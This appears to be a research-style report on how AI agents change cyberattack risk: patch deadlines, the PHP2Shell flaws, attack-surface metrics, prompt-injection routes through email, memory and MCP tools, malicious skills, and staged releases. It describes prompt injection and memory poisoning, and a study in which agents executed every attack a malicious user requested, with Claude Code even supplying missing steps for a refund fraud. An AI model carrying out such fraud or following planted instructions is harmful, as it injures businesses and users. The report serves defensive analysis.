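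When attackers use an agent, it matters how quickly victims install patches, even if the agent is hosted. The agent's developer can close a criminal's account within minutes, which may stop the current operation. But the criminal can switch to another model with similar capabilities, while the targeted server may stay unpatched for months. Fast server-side fixes to hosted agents are therefore much more reassuring for attacks on agents than for attacks that use them.

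### CISA's deadlines

Governments can try to speed up patching by setting deadlines. Until June 2026, US federal agencies had 15 days to fix flaws in systems reachable from the internet and roughly two weeks to fix flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, according to the patching company Automox. On 10 June, CISA replaced both rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

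The directive sorts flaws by four questions, which the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy lists:

- Can someone reach the vulnerable system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

Depending on the answers, CISA's *BOD 26-04* sets a deadline of 3, 14 or 60 days, or lets the agency wait until the system's next major upgrade. CyberScoop reports that if all four answers point to high risk, the agency has three days and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Patching doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier or make stolen passwords safe again. For the most urgent cases, the accompanying guidance tells agencies to work out what is affected within two hours of a flaw's addition to the KEV list, and to save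 evidence and apply critical patches within 24 hours.

A three-day deadline is still too slow for the fastest attackers. If attacks begin 20 hours after a patch is released and an agency patches at an even pace over three days, 72% of its systems are unpatched when the attacks start. But average exposure falls to less than a day per system, from 62 days under the exponential model with a 63-day mean. Even if the agency patched everything at the last minute, exposure would be just over two days. The deadline reduces exposure mainly by preventing the longest delays, provided that agencies comply and know about all their systems. CISA therefore also requires them to identify and label everything that outsiders can reach.

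This calculation assumes the three days start when the patch is released. If a flaw becomes urgent only when CISA lists it, the three days may start later. Until it is listed, an agency has to judge its urgency from the other three questions. Agencies would have had to do this for the two Langflow flaws missing from CISA's list.

Letting agencies postpone low-risk fixes is sensible because only about 0.6% of new CVEs were known to have been exploited within 31 days. Postponing these fixes frees staff to work on urgent flaws. A postponed flaw can become urgent overnight, so under the directive the deadline changes when the facts change. An agency can also gain time by taking a system off the internet.

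The rules will also affect some hosted agents. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make its matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Those rules can speed up repairs to the software around a model, but they do little about prompt injection, for which a deadline would have no clear meaning.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers prepared emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The flaws affected versions back to 5.4, from 2012. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had long known about the problem. The developers planned to release the fixes and end the embargo at the same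 time, 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

At least one attacker knew about the flaws before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects dated statements from those involved, including Amazon's report of an exploitation attempt against one of its decoys on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned about the flaws. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that OffSeq, a security company, saw its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release. Between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on the day of the release, Amazon recorded further attempts, apparently from several attackers, but could not tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system.

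Website owners could not patch during those hours, so many put their sites into maintenance mode, and government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*. Taking a site down ends its exposure at once, however slowly patches spread, but visitors can no longer use it. The developer of a hosted agent can similarly switch off a risky feature for everyone while it works on a fix.

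*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of mass exploitation attempts to shortly after the patches were released. By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Despite these attempts, nobody had reported mass exploitation. Unit 42 had also withdrawn an earlier statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

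Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained control of decoys running an unpatched version of PHP. Karimi's setup made the attack unusually easy, so these cases prove that it could work but not that it would work on most servers. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October.

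The most serious known case was a targeted attack. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an apparently Chinese campaign that took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers had adapted the exploit to one vendor's firewall software and combined it with a second flaw, in Linux. They had also installed Claude Code and an AI tool for offensive security, though this doesn't show how much of the work AI did. Dream published its findings on 26 October, the same day as the reports that there had been no mass exploitation. Its findings are consistent with those reports, because 25 servers are a tiny fraction of the machines that run PHP.

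The time to exploit for PHP2Shell depends on which event counts as the first attack. Under CISA's rules, a failed attempt on a decoy counts as exploitation, which gives a figure of −4 days. Counting only working attacks would give 3 days, because Karimi's evidence of them is dated 24 October. On the 63-day exponential, about 95% of systems would still have been unpatched on 24 October, but little happened to most of them.

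Fast patching is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the disaster didn't happen. The exploit was hard to use. According to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, whom Tsai quotes, an attacker has to hit the same slot in the server's memory repeatedly, which is feasible on a quiet test machine but difficult on a busy website where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. This protection may be temporary. The security firm Trail of Bits has built, but not released, an exploit it describes as production-grade, and Wiz, another security firm, reports that some of its partners have exploits that work against a variety of targets. A server that was safe in October only because the available attacks were unreliable could become easy to attack if a better exploit leaks.

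Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. With hindsight, many sites could have stayed online. But on 21 October their owners knew that the details had leaked and that attackers were already trying the exploit, and they didn't yet know how unreliable it was. Going offline for a few hours was reasonable for most of them. It would be less reasonable if AI tools found a comparable flaw every month.

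How fast sites patched is harder to establish. The internet-scanning company Censys runs the *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, a public tracker that is updated hourly and relies on the version each PHP server reports. It counts a server as patched when a scan first finds it on a fixed version after an earlier scan found it on an affected one. This is better than counting the affected servers that remain, because that count also falls when a site goes offline without installing a fix.

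Version numbers are an unreliable guide to whether a server is patched. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) explains that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports PHP 8.3.6, well below the official fixed release of 8.3.36. Ubuntu's maintainers add the security fix to the old version and keep its number, so a scan could count this server as vulnerable for years. A scan could also miss a vulnerable server if an administrator installs the new version but doesn't restart the web server, which then keeps running the old code.

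A large share of PHP services had no official fix to install. The PHP developers released patches for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older, according to *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026). OffSeq notes that source code fixes exist for versions 7.4 to 8.1, so some of these servers may be safe. Administrators who hide their version number may also be more careful than average, in which case three in four would be too high for PHP as a whole. But anyone on a version older than 7.4 probably has to upgrade to a newer version of PHP first, which may break an old website.

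CISA added the flaws to its KEV list in the last week of October and gave federal agencies until Thursday, apparently 29 October, to patch them. The deadline was eight days after the fixes were released and twelve days after the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws. The hosting company DreamHost had applied the official updates across its entire network by 22 October, a week before the deadline, and its customers did not have to install anything.

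## How new features enlarge what can be attacked

A new feature can give attackers several new ways into an agent at once. For example, an agent that gains an email connector starts reading text from anyone who knows the user's address.

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed a way to measure ordinary software's exposure to attack. They counted a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs, so people can compare two versions even if nobody has yet found the flaws in either.

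### Measuring an attack surface

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned the idea into a systematic method, and Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, published a journal version. The method covers three kinds of resource:

- Entry and exit points, which are the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out.
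- Channels, such as network connections, through which an attacker can reach the system.
- Stored data, such as files, that both the system and an attacker can read or change.

Each item's score is its likely damage divided by the effort an attacker needs. For code, damage depends on the code's privileges, and effort depends on the access an attacker must first obtain. In one of the 2007 examples, code with full control of the machine has a damage rating of 5. Its score is 5 if anyone can reach it, which has an effort rating of 1, but 1.67 if it is behind a login, which has an effort rating of 3. Adding the scores within each kind of resource gives three totals.

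Manadhata and colleagues compared the attack surfaces of two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Courier scored higher for entry and exit points (522 to 383.6) and stored data (72.13 to 66.5), while Cyrus scored higher for channels (3.25 to 2.25). Courier's published counts and weights give about 474 for entry and exit points, not 522, but that is still higher than Cyrus's score. An administrator who mainly fears a takeover of the machine should prefer Cyrus, and one who worries about open connections should prefer Courier.

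The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can decide the result. When the researchers widened the gaps between privilege scores, they reversed the ranking of two file-transfer programs. Of 20 system administrators they surveyed, 14 agreed that the damage-to-effort ratio indicates how likely an attack is, and four disagreed. The Sasser worm offers some anecdotal support. It spread through a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP, but it did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators.

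A high score means that attackers can probably do more damage with less effort by exploiting whatever flaws a system has, even if it has few.

### An agent before and after three new features

Suppose a law firm has an agent that answers questions about client files. Staff use it through a chat window behind a login. It has three entry and exit points: the question, the answer and the function that reads files. The firm then adds a web browser, an email connector and memory.

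The firm and the weights in this example are invented. The agent acts with a lawyer's permissions, so each entry and exit point scores 3 for damage, while channels and stored data score 1. Effort scores 3 if an attacker needs a staff login and 1 if not.

| Feature | Entry and exit points | Channels | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 (client files) |
| Browser: reads pages, submits forms | +6 | +1 | 0 |
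| Email: reads and sends messages | +6 | +1 | +1 (mailbox) |
| Memory: saves and recalls notes | +6 | 0 | +1 (notes) |
| Total | 21 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The number of entry and exit points triples, from three to nine, but their weighted total rises sevenfold because strangers can reach all the new ones. Memory has a larger effect when the agent already reads web pages and email, because a stranger's text can then end up in it. If the firm had added memory first, only staff could have put anything into it, and it would have added 2 to the first column instead of 6.

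The firm could also lower the total without removing a feature. If the agent had only a stranger's permissions while browsing, as the NCSC's David C advises, the browser's damage score would fall to 1 and the browser would add 2 to the total instead of 6.

### Why the risks multiply

Adding up weights does not account for how features combine. To steal a client's file through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads the attacker's text, has access to the file and can send data out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) credits Willison with the name "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

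The number of possible routes for theft is roughly the number of untrusted sources times the number of private stores times the number of ways out. The original agent has no untrusted source and no way out, so it has no routes. The browser creates one, from a web page to the client files and out through the web. Email adds a second of each, which raises the number of routes from 1 to 8 (2 × 2 × 2), while the weighted total for entry and exit points rises only from 9 to 15. Memory adds a third private store, which brings the number of routes to 12.

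Because the three ingredients are multiplied, defenders can bring the count to zero by removing any one of them. This is hard in practice, since an agent can leak text just by opening a web address that contains it. The count also treats all routes as equally usable and covers only theft. An agent that cannot send anything out can still delete files or give a lawyer false information.

Memory also allows an attack to cause harm weeks later, which neither calculation accounts for. Chu cites an experiment in which attackers planted entries in an agent's memory with 98.2% success, using only queries. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that carry over between sessions, so a developer who relies on them won't learn how well a new memory feature resists such attacks.

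### What browser features cost

Web browsers went through a similar expansion. Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017) compared the benefits and security risks of 74 standards in Firefox in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*. Each standard is a group of related functions that websites can use, for example to play audio or draw 3D graphics.

To measure each standard's benefit, two students independently visited up to 40 websites that used it. They spent a minute on each site with the standard switched on and another with it off, then judged whether they could still do what they came to do. They agreed about 97% of the time. To measure each standard's security risk, the researchers counted past CVEs, attacks described in academic papers and the lines of code that existed only for that standard.

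Switching off any one of more than 60% of the standards made no noticeable difference. Fewer than 1% of sites needed WebGL, which draws 3D graphics, yet it had 22 serious CVEs since 2010. About 34% of sites needed the standard that lets a page respond to clicks, and it had none. The researchers then tested two restricted browsers:

| Standards blocked | Past CVEs avoided | Popular sites broken | Less popular sites broken |
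|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 74 | 52% | 7% | 4% |
| 45 of 74 | 72% | 16% | 12% |

Blocking the first 15 standards brings most of the gain, because it removes features that are risky and rarely needed. The students never logged in to a site, so the true loss of usefulness is probably higher. Past CVE counts also partly reflect where researchers looked. But even complicated applications needed few exceptions to the stricter setting: one extra standard for Google Maps, two for Google's document editor and three for YouTube.

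An agent's developer could use the same method, switching off each tool in turn and recording which tasks fail. The security risk of each tool would be harder to measure, because a browser feature usually becomes dangerous through a coding mistake, whereas an email tool can leak a contract while working as its programmers intended.

### The honeymoon after a release

New software tends to go unharmed for a while, even though it has flaws from the start. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, using flaws published between 1999 and early 2008. They measured the time from each release to the publication of its first exploitable flaw, and from the first flaw to the second. If people find the easy flaws first, the first interval should be shorter.

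The first wait was longer than the second in 431 releases (62%), a pattern Clark and colleagues call the honeymoon effect. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

The effect is fairly modest. If flaws surfaced at random at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one half the time. The releases are also not independent, because 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, so one old flaw could end the honeymoon of several releases. Still, the result contradicts the expectation that flaws turn up fastest right after release.

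Clark and colleagues think that people need time to get to know a program before they can find its flaws. Their data support this, since the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for flaws in inherited code. For 21% of first flaws there was no honeymoon, because the flaw was already public when the release came out. Including these cases lowers the median honeymoon to 83 days. Every new agent is in the same position with prompt injection, a weakness that is already public when the agent is released.

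If attackers need time mainly to become familiar with new code, automated search should shorten the honeymoon, because an AI agent can read an unfamiliar program in hours. OpenClaw is a possible example. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026, about six a day. The count begins 68 days after OpenClaw's launch, compared with a median honeymoon of 115 days for the open-source releases in Clark's study. But OpenClaw became popular in late January, and the first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, so human attention alone could explain the timing.

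Developers can also search for flaws automatically before release, which would remove some that outsiders might otherwise find in the first weeks. A shorter honeymoon is likely but unproven. A fair test would repeat Clark's study with releases from 2025 and 2026, comparing programs of similar popularity, but nobody appears to have done this.

Just over half of the OpenClaw advisories concerned two places where data enters. Of these, 121 were about the gateway that links the agent's parts, and 119 were about the channels that bring in messages. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model works from. This fits the attack surface metric's emphasis on entry points, though advisories mostly record coding mistakes and probably understate prompt injection.

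### Growth in MCP servers

Anyone, not just companies, can add features to agents by writing a server that offers them tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's software fetches a list of tools from the server, each with a description in ordinary language, and the model selects a tool based on these descriptions. Some servers run on the user's computer and others on the internet.

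The Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from November 2024. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found 8,060 valid servers across six marketplaces, where more than half of the listings were placeholders, copies or abandoned projects. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found more than 20,000 servers in the largest registry alone. The official registry, whose records start in September 2025, had 21,643 servers by August 2026, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026).

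These counts come from registries with different rules, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them. Many servers in the official registry may be older projects that developers added when it opened. Still, agents can now connect to thousands of tools that did not exist two years ago.

Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness and flagged at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of them. A manual check of 294 findings confirmed only 165. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of servers to about 7.6%. The most common serious weakness was an ordinary one, letting anyone on the network connect without a login.

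The scan found no obvious case of tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. This is only mildly reassuring, because the scanner could extract tool descriptions from just 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories and would have missed disguised instructions.

A server can also change after a user has approved it. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions. More than half of the individual changes were to packages, and about 30% were to descriptions. The most worrying change, a move to a different host under the same name, was rarer and affected 370 servers (4.2%). The protocol does not notify users who have already installed these servers. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine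 move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of what each version's tools do, so a review at installation is little guide to what the server does a month later.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) examined live servers instead of code. In May 2026, the scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 MCP addresses open to the internet. In July, Padilla confirmed 640 working servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Of the 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access.

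The 91.8% includes some servers that required a password-like key, so the share that anyone could use is smaller. In the only scanning round that recorded it, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone run their tools without credentials. Padilla excluded from the tests any server that rejected the first connection for lack of a login, so the sample omits the best-protected servers. Still, 23% is high for servers that may be able to run commands or query a database.

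Three days after that round, 193 of the 464 servers had stopped responding. Short-lived servers give attackers less time, but they also make repairs hard to check, because a server that disappears may return at another address with the same flaw.

### Growth in add-on skills

Skills, the add-ons that OpenClaw and other agents use, have spread even faster. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 42,447 from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced them. Of the 31,132 that remained after filtering, 5.2% had high-severity weaknesses. The true share may have been higher, because the researchers excluded 7,353 skills whose code had already been deleted, and malicious skills are more likely to be deleted.

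*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of skills on OpenClaw's marketplace nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026. By the end of the study, fewer new skills were appearing each month than at the spring peak, so a forecast based on the spring alone would have been much too high.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

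- Koi's early audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, gave 12%.
- Cisco reported over 800, roughly 20% of ClawHub, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026).
- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand in a historical copy of ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.
- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills from public registries, or 0.16%.

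Much of the difference comes from where and when people looked. A few prolific attackers targeted ClawHub, which raised its percentage. The results also depend on how strict the test is. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 83% of the flagged skills on which reviewers reached a decision were malicious, or 89% if tools made for security testing are included. Of the malicious skills, 82 hid their purpose behind a useful function. A strict test misses some of these, but loosening it adds harmless skills to the count.

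These totals don't measure a particular user's attack surface. An agent connected to three servers does not become easier to attack when others publish a thousand more, unless it can find and install new ones by itself. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so a flaw in one popular skill could matter more than flaws in hundreds of obscure ones.

Users can also enlarge the attack surface through how they set up an agent. OpenClaw's gateway is meant to be reachable only from the user's own computer. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, of which more than 15,000 could be taken over through known flaws. The larger figure is second-hand and surprisingly high for a personal assistant. The paper attributes the exposure to configuration mistakes, installation on cloud servers and users who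 opened the gateway on purpose.

### Whether an agent can reduce the surface

Each new feature so far has enlarged the attack surface, but an agent could also narrow access to an existing service. If customers can reach a shop only through an agent that searches, orders and returns goods, an attacker may no longer be able to send the unusual requests that the shop's website would accept.

In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 44 known flaws in 12 families of web application. The attacker is a malicious customer who already knows the flaw and asks an agent to carry out the attack. They ran each attack three ways: directly against the application, through a script that used the agent's interface, and through an agent using the same interface. The interface designers worked from 50 legitimate tasks and did not know about the flaws.

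| Interface | Flaws still exploitable | Legitimate tasks supported | Task attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool for each of the application's documented functions | 42 of 44 (95%) | 92% | 89% |
| One tool for each task | 40 of 44 (91%) | 84% | 82% |
| A single box for plain-language requests | 17 of 44 (39%) | 46% | 41% |

When the interface offered one tool for each task, four flaws could no longer be exploited because each needed a function or an input that the interface lacked. Two involved handling files or similar resources, and exploiting such flaws may require uploading or importing something. Nearly all the flaws in business rules could still be exploited, because that takes only ordinary-looking requests.

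None of the agents refused an attack that the interface allowed. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each carried out all 40, and xAI's Grok Build carried out 38. Grok Build botched or abandoned the other two, and it also completed fewer legitimate tasks. In one attack, the attacker asked for a refund without returning the goods, and Claude Code added two necessary steps that the attacker had left out, looking up the order and starting the return process.

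With the plain-language interface, 27 of the 44 attacks failed. The interface stopped 24 of them, and Claude Code failed to carry out the other three. But the interface also no longer supported 27 of the 50 legitimate tasks. That is a much worse trade-off than blocking Snyder's first 15 browser standards, probably because browsers had many features that few sites needed, while Yang and colleagues built their interfaces only from useful tasks. Some of the protection came from strict input checks rather than from lost tasks. On the 21 tasks that all three designs supported, 16 of 17 related flaws stayed exploitable through the first interface and 9 through the plain-language one. Of the eight attacks that failed through the plain-language interface, six failed because it passed on only values of an expected type and range, which removed the harmful part of the request. Claude Code failed to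 carry out the other two. Strict input checks could therefore be worthwhile even in an interface that keeps all its functions.

An agent reduces the attack surface only if it replaces the existing interface. All 44 flaws worked directly against the application, so if the shop keeps its website open, an attacker can bypass the agent, and the shop has one more interface to defend. The study also leaves out prompt injection, which the shop's customers are exposed to once their agents read text written by strangers. Agents can therefore reduce the attack surface, but they will only enlarge it for most services that add one to what they already have.

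### What a larger surface predicts

*A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* states that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface means more potential attacks. The condition that the attacker stays the same matters because a successful feature also brings in more users and more valuable data, which attract new attackers.

The attack surface metric doesn't count users, so two agents with identical tools and settings have the same attack surface even if one has fifty users and the other has fifty million. Attackers turned to OpenClaw's marketplace in the week the agent became famous, when it had more possible victims but nearly the same attack surface as before.

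Kraishan's corrected rate implies that about 1,100 of the scanned MCP servers have a serious weakness, while VulnCheck listed only 28 exploited flaws in AI products of all kinds in the first half of 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many small servers will never get a CVE entry and attacks on them may go unnoticed. But half of the scanned servers had no stars on GitHub, and criminals gain little by breaking into software that nobody uses.

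A list of new features is therefore a good guide to which attacks have become possible, especially when a feature supplies the missing part of Willison's trifecta. But it doesn't help much in predicting when those attacks will start, which a developer can judge better from how many people have switched the feature on and what their agents can reach.

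## The case for deploying agents in stages

A developer can first release a new agent feature to a small number of users and limit what their agents can access. The case for starting this way depends on which of these the developer limits, and on whether the concern is that attackers will target the agent or use it to attack others.

### Four things a developer can stage

People use "staged deployment" for at least four policies, which a developer can combine:

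- Number of users: the agent goes to 1% of customers, then 10%, then all of them.
- Permissions: everyone gets the agent, but at first it can only read email, and the ability to send it comes later.
- Dangerous skills: the model refuses requests such as writing exploits, and the developer lifts the restriction for customers it has checked.
- Order of access: selected defenders get the model before the public does. The time between the two releases is a defender-first window.

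| What the developer stages | Effect on attacks on an agent | Effect on attacks with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Limits the number of victims | Small, because one criminal among the users is enough |
| Permissions | Limits the damage to each victim | Some, unless attackers can connect the model to their own tools |
| Dangerous skills | Small, because planted instructions often ask for something ordinary | Slows attackers until they get round the restriction or find a substitute |
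| Order of access | Some, if early users report flaws in the agent | Gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers have the model |

The benefits in the right-hand column last only while the developer controls who has the model. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that access controls fail once models are widely available, and that even restricted models can leak or be copied. If criminals steal a model during a thousand-user trial, the trial still protects the developer's other customers from having their agents hijacked, but the criminals can use their copy against anyone.

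Some developers cannot limit the number of users. Anyone could download OpenClaw from its first day, for example. But its marketplace could have opened in stages, starting with add-ons from a few vetted publishers, which would have blocked the route attackers took in January 2026.

### The argument for starting small

The argument for a small first stage has four premises:

1. Attackers act sooner than most fixes arrive.
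2. Harm grows with the number of exposed users.
3. The developer can find flaws during a small stage and fix them before the next one.
4. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

Attackers can clearly act before flaws are fixed when users have to install the fixes themselves. The first attackers reached the Langflow decoys within a day, while patches often take weeks to spread. This advantage is less certain with hosted agents, because developers can fix them quickly on their own servers, but attackers may still have time to act because the developer may take a long time to notice a hijacking.

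The second premise holds for attacks that work on every user, such as a planted instruction on a popular website. Harm may even grow faster than the number of users, since a bigger product attracts more attackers. But some users are more valuable to a thief than others, so if the first 1% of customers are banks and law firms, they could account for far more than 1% of the possible losses. The premise is mostly false for attacks carried out with an agent, because the victims need not be users.

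The third premise is the weakest, because a small trial may not attract real attackers. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an exploit costs largely the same to build however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on widely deployed systems. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to build and earns $2 on average for each user it can reach. It would bring in $2 million against a million users, but only $20,000 against a trial of 10,000, which just covers the cost. An attacker who discovers the flaw during the trial therefore has good reason to keep quiet and wait for the full launch.

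This may change as AI makes attacks cheaper. If the same attack cost $2,000 to build, it would return ten times its cost even during the trial. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to lower costs enough to make many small targets worth attacking. Small trials would then be more dangerous for participants, but the developer would learn more from them.

A developer can also hire testers, who have a reason to look for flaws even when the agent has few users to exploit. But finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a fix. The developer can lower the success rate of prompt injection but not eliminate it, so it has to decide in advance what rate is low enough for the next stage. Otherwise it will either wait forever or move on at a scheduled date, whatever the rate is.

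Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much people lose by not having the agent and how quickly the developer finds flaws.

### A rollout in numbers

Suppose a million customers want a hosted agent that has one serious flaw, which attackers exploit from the first day. The developer can launch to everyone at once, or give the agent to 1% of customers for 30 days, 10% for the next 30 days and then everyone. If the developer discovers the attack during one of the small stages, it stays at that stage until it has fixed the flaw.

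The table measures exposure in user-days. One user who has the flawed agent for one day adds one user-day.

| Days to discover the attack | Further days to repair the flaw | Exposure, launch to everyone | Exposure, staged launch | Staged as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 million | 0.1 million | 1% |
| 20 | 25 | 45 million | 0.45 million | 1% |
| 40 | 35 | 75 million | 4.8 million | 6% |
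| 65 | 10 | 75 million | 18.3 million | 24% |

Slow repair does little harm if the developer has already stopped the rollout, but slow discovery is much worse. In both of the last two rows, the flaw lasts 75 days, but exposure under the staged launch is almost four times as high when the developer discovers the attack only after everyone has the agent.

These figures assume that the developer discovers the attack equally fast in both kinds of launch. This assumption favors staging, because a launch with a hundredth of the users has fewer victims to complain and fewer attackers for the developer to notice. The next table instead assumes that discovery takes a fixed amount of exposure and repair takes another 10 days.

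| User-days needed for discovery | Full launch: discovery | Full launch: total exposure | Staged launch: discovery | Staged launch: total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Day 0.2 | 10.2 million | Day 20 | 0.3 million |
| 2 million | Day 2 | 12 million | Day 47 | 3 million |
| 5 million | Day 5 | 15 million | Day 62 | 15 million |

If the attack shows up after 200,000 user-days, staging prevents 97% of the exposure, because the flaw is fixed while only 10,000 people have the agent. If it takes 5 million user-days, staging prevents none of the exposure, because the small stages end before anyone notices the attack, and most customers have waited two months for no benefit. A small stage therefore helps only if the flaw can be found during it, which is why paid testers and good monitoring matter so much.

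The 60-day schedule also deprives customers of 56.7 million user-days of use, even if the agent turns out to have no flaw. If a day's use is worth 50 cents, that loss is about $28 million. For the flaw in the top row of the first table, staging prevents 9.9 million user-days of exposure, so it is worthwhile only if exposed users would lose more than $2.86 a day on average. If only one launch in four has such a flaw, that threshold rises to about $11 a day. A flawed agent that can make bank payments might cause losses that large, but one that suggests recipes would not.

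Shorter stages are much cheaper. With two stages of three days each, the developer would discover the same flaw on day 5 and hold the launch at 10% until day 10. Exposure would be 0.73 million user-days, which is more than with the 30-day stages but only 7% of the exposure in a full launch. If one launch in four is flawed, the break-even loss falls from about $11 a day to about $1.40. The longer stages are worthwhile only for flaws that take weeks to discover.

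### Staged releases so far

Landolt and colleagues cite the staged release of GPT-2 as an early example. OpenAI published the language model in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, because it worried about uses such as fake news. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release. This could mean that the caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. GPT-2 only wrote text, so its release provides little evidence about attacks on agents.

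Developers of browser agents have limited the number of early users. Anthropic first offered Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and widened access over the following months. OpenAI released the agent in its Atlas browser as a preview for paying customers that October. These previews limit the number of victims, but there is little sign that they reveal the important flaws. OpenAI found the resignation-letter attack with its own automated attacker. The weakness that let other browser extensions forge clicks in Claude for Chrome became public only in July 2026, long after the 1,000-subscriber trial.

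The leading American developers limit access to hacking skills by checking who their customers are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes Claude's safeguards for security professionals whose work needs it. These programmes let defenders do work that the ordinary product would block, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. Because they have no planned end date, they are closer to permanent licences than to a stage of deployment.

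### Differential access

A June 2025 proposal, known as differential access, sets out how a developer could favour defenders when it releases a model with strong hacking skills. It has three grades of restriction:

- Promote access, for less dangerous skills. Anyone may use the model, and the developer encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with early access or funding.
- Manage access, for medium and higher risks. The developer checks customers' identities, gives each group only the abilities it needs and monitors what it does with them.
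- Deny by default, for the most dangerous skills. Only a few carefully checked defenders get access.

In one version of the strictest grade, a government or developer keeps the model to itself and uses it to run simulated attacks for other organisations. A power company, for example, could learn where it is vulnerable without having access to the model.

Under the proposal, the choice of grade also depends on how safely a defender could use the model and how much others depend on that defender. A rural hospital, for example, is important to its patients but may have nobody on staff who could run a hacking agent safely, so it might benefit more from a security company that has access. A developer could also start with the suppliers of widely used software, since each flaw they fix protects many others.

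The proposal acknowledges that restricting access can backfire, because defenders without access fall behind if attackers get a similar model elsewhere. It suggests that a developer may do better to promote access when freely available models are already as capable as its own. A defender-first policy therefore needs a plan for when a comparable model becomes available elsewhere.

### Project Glasswing

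Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to give defenders access to a new AI capability before attackers have it. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and withheld the model from the public. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the project began with twelve major technology partners, who found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

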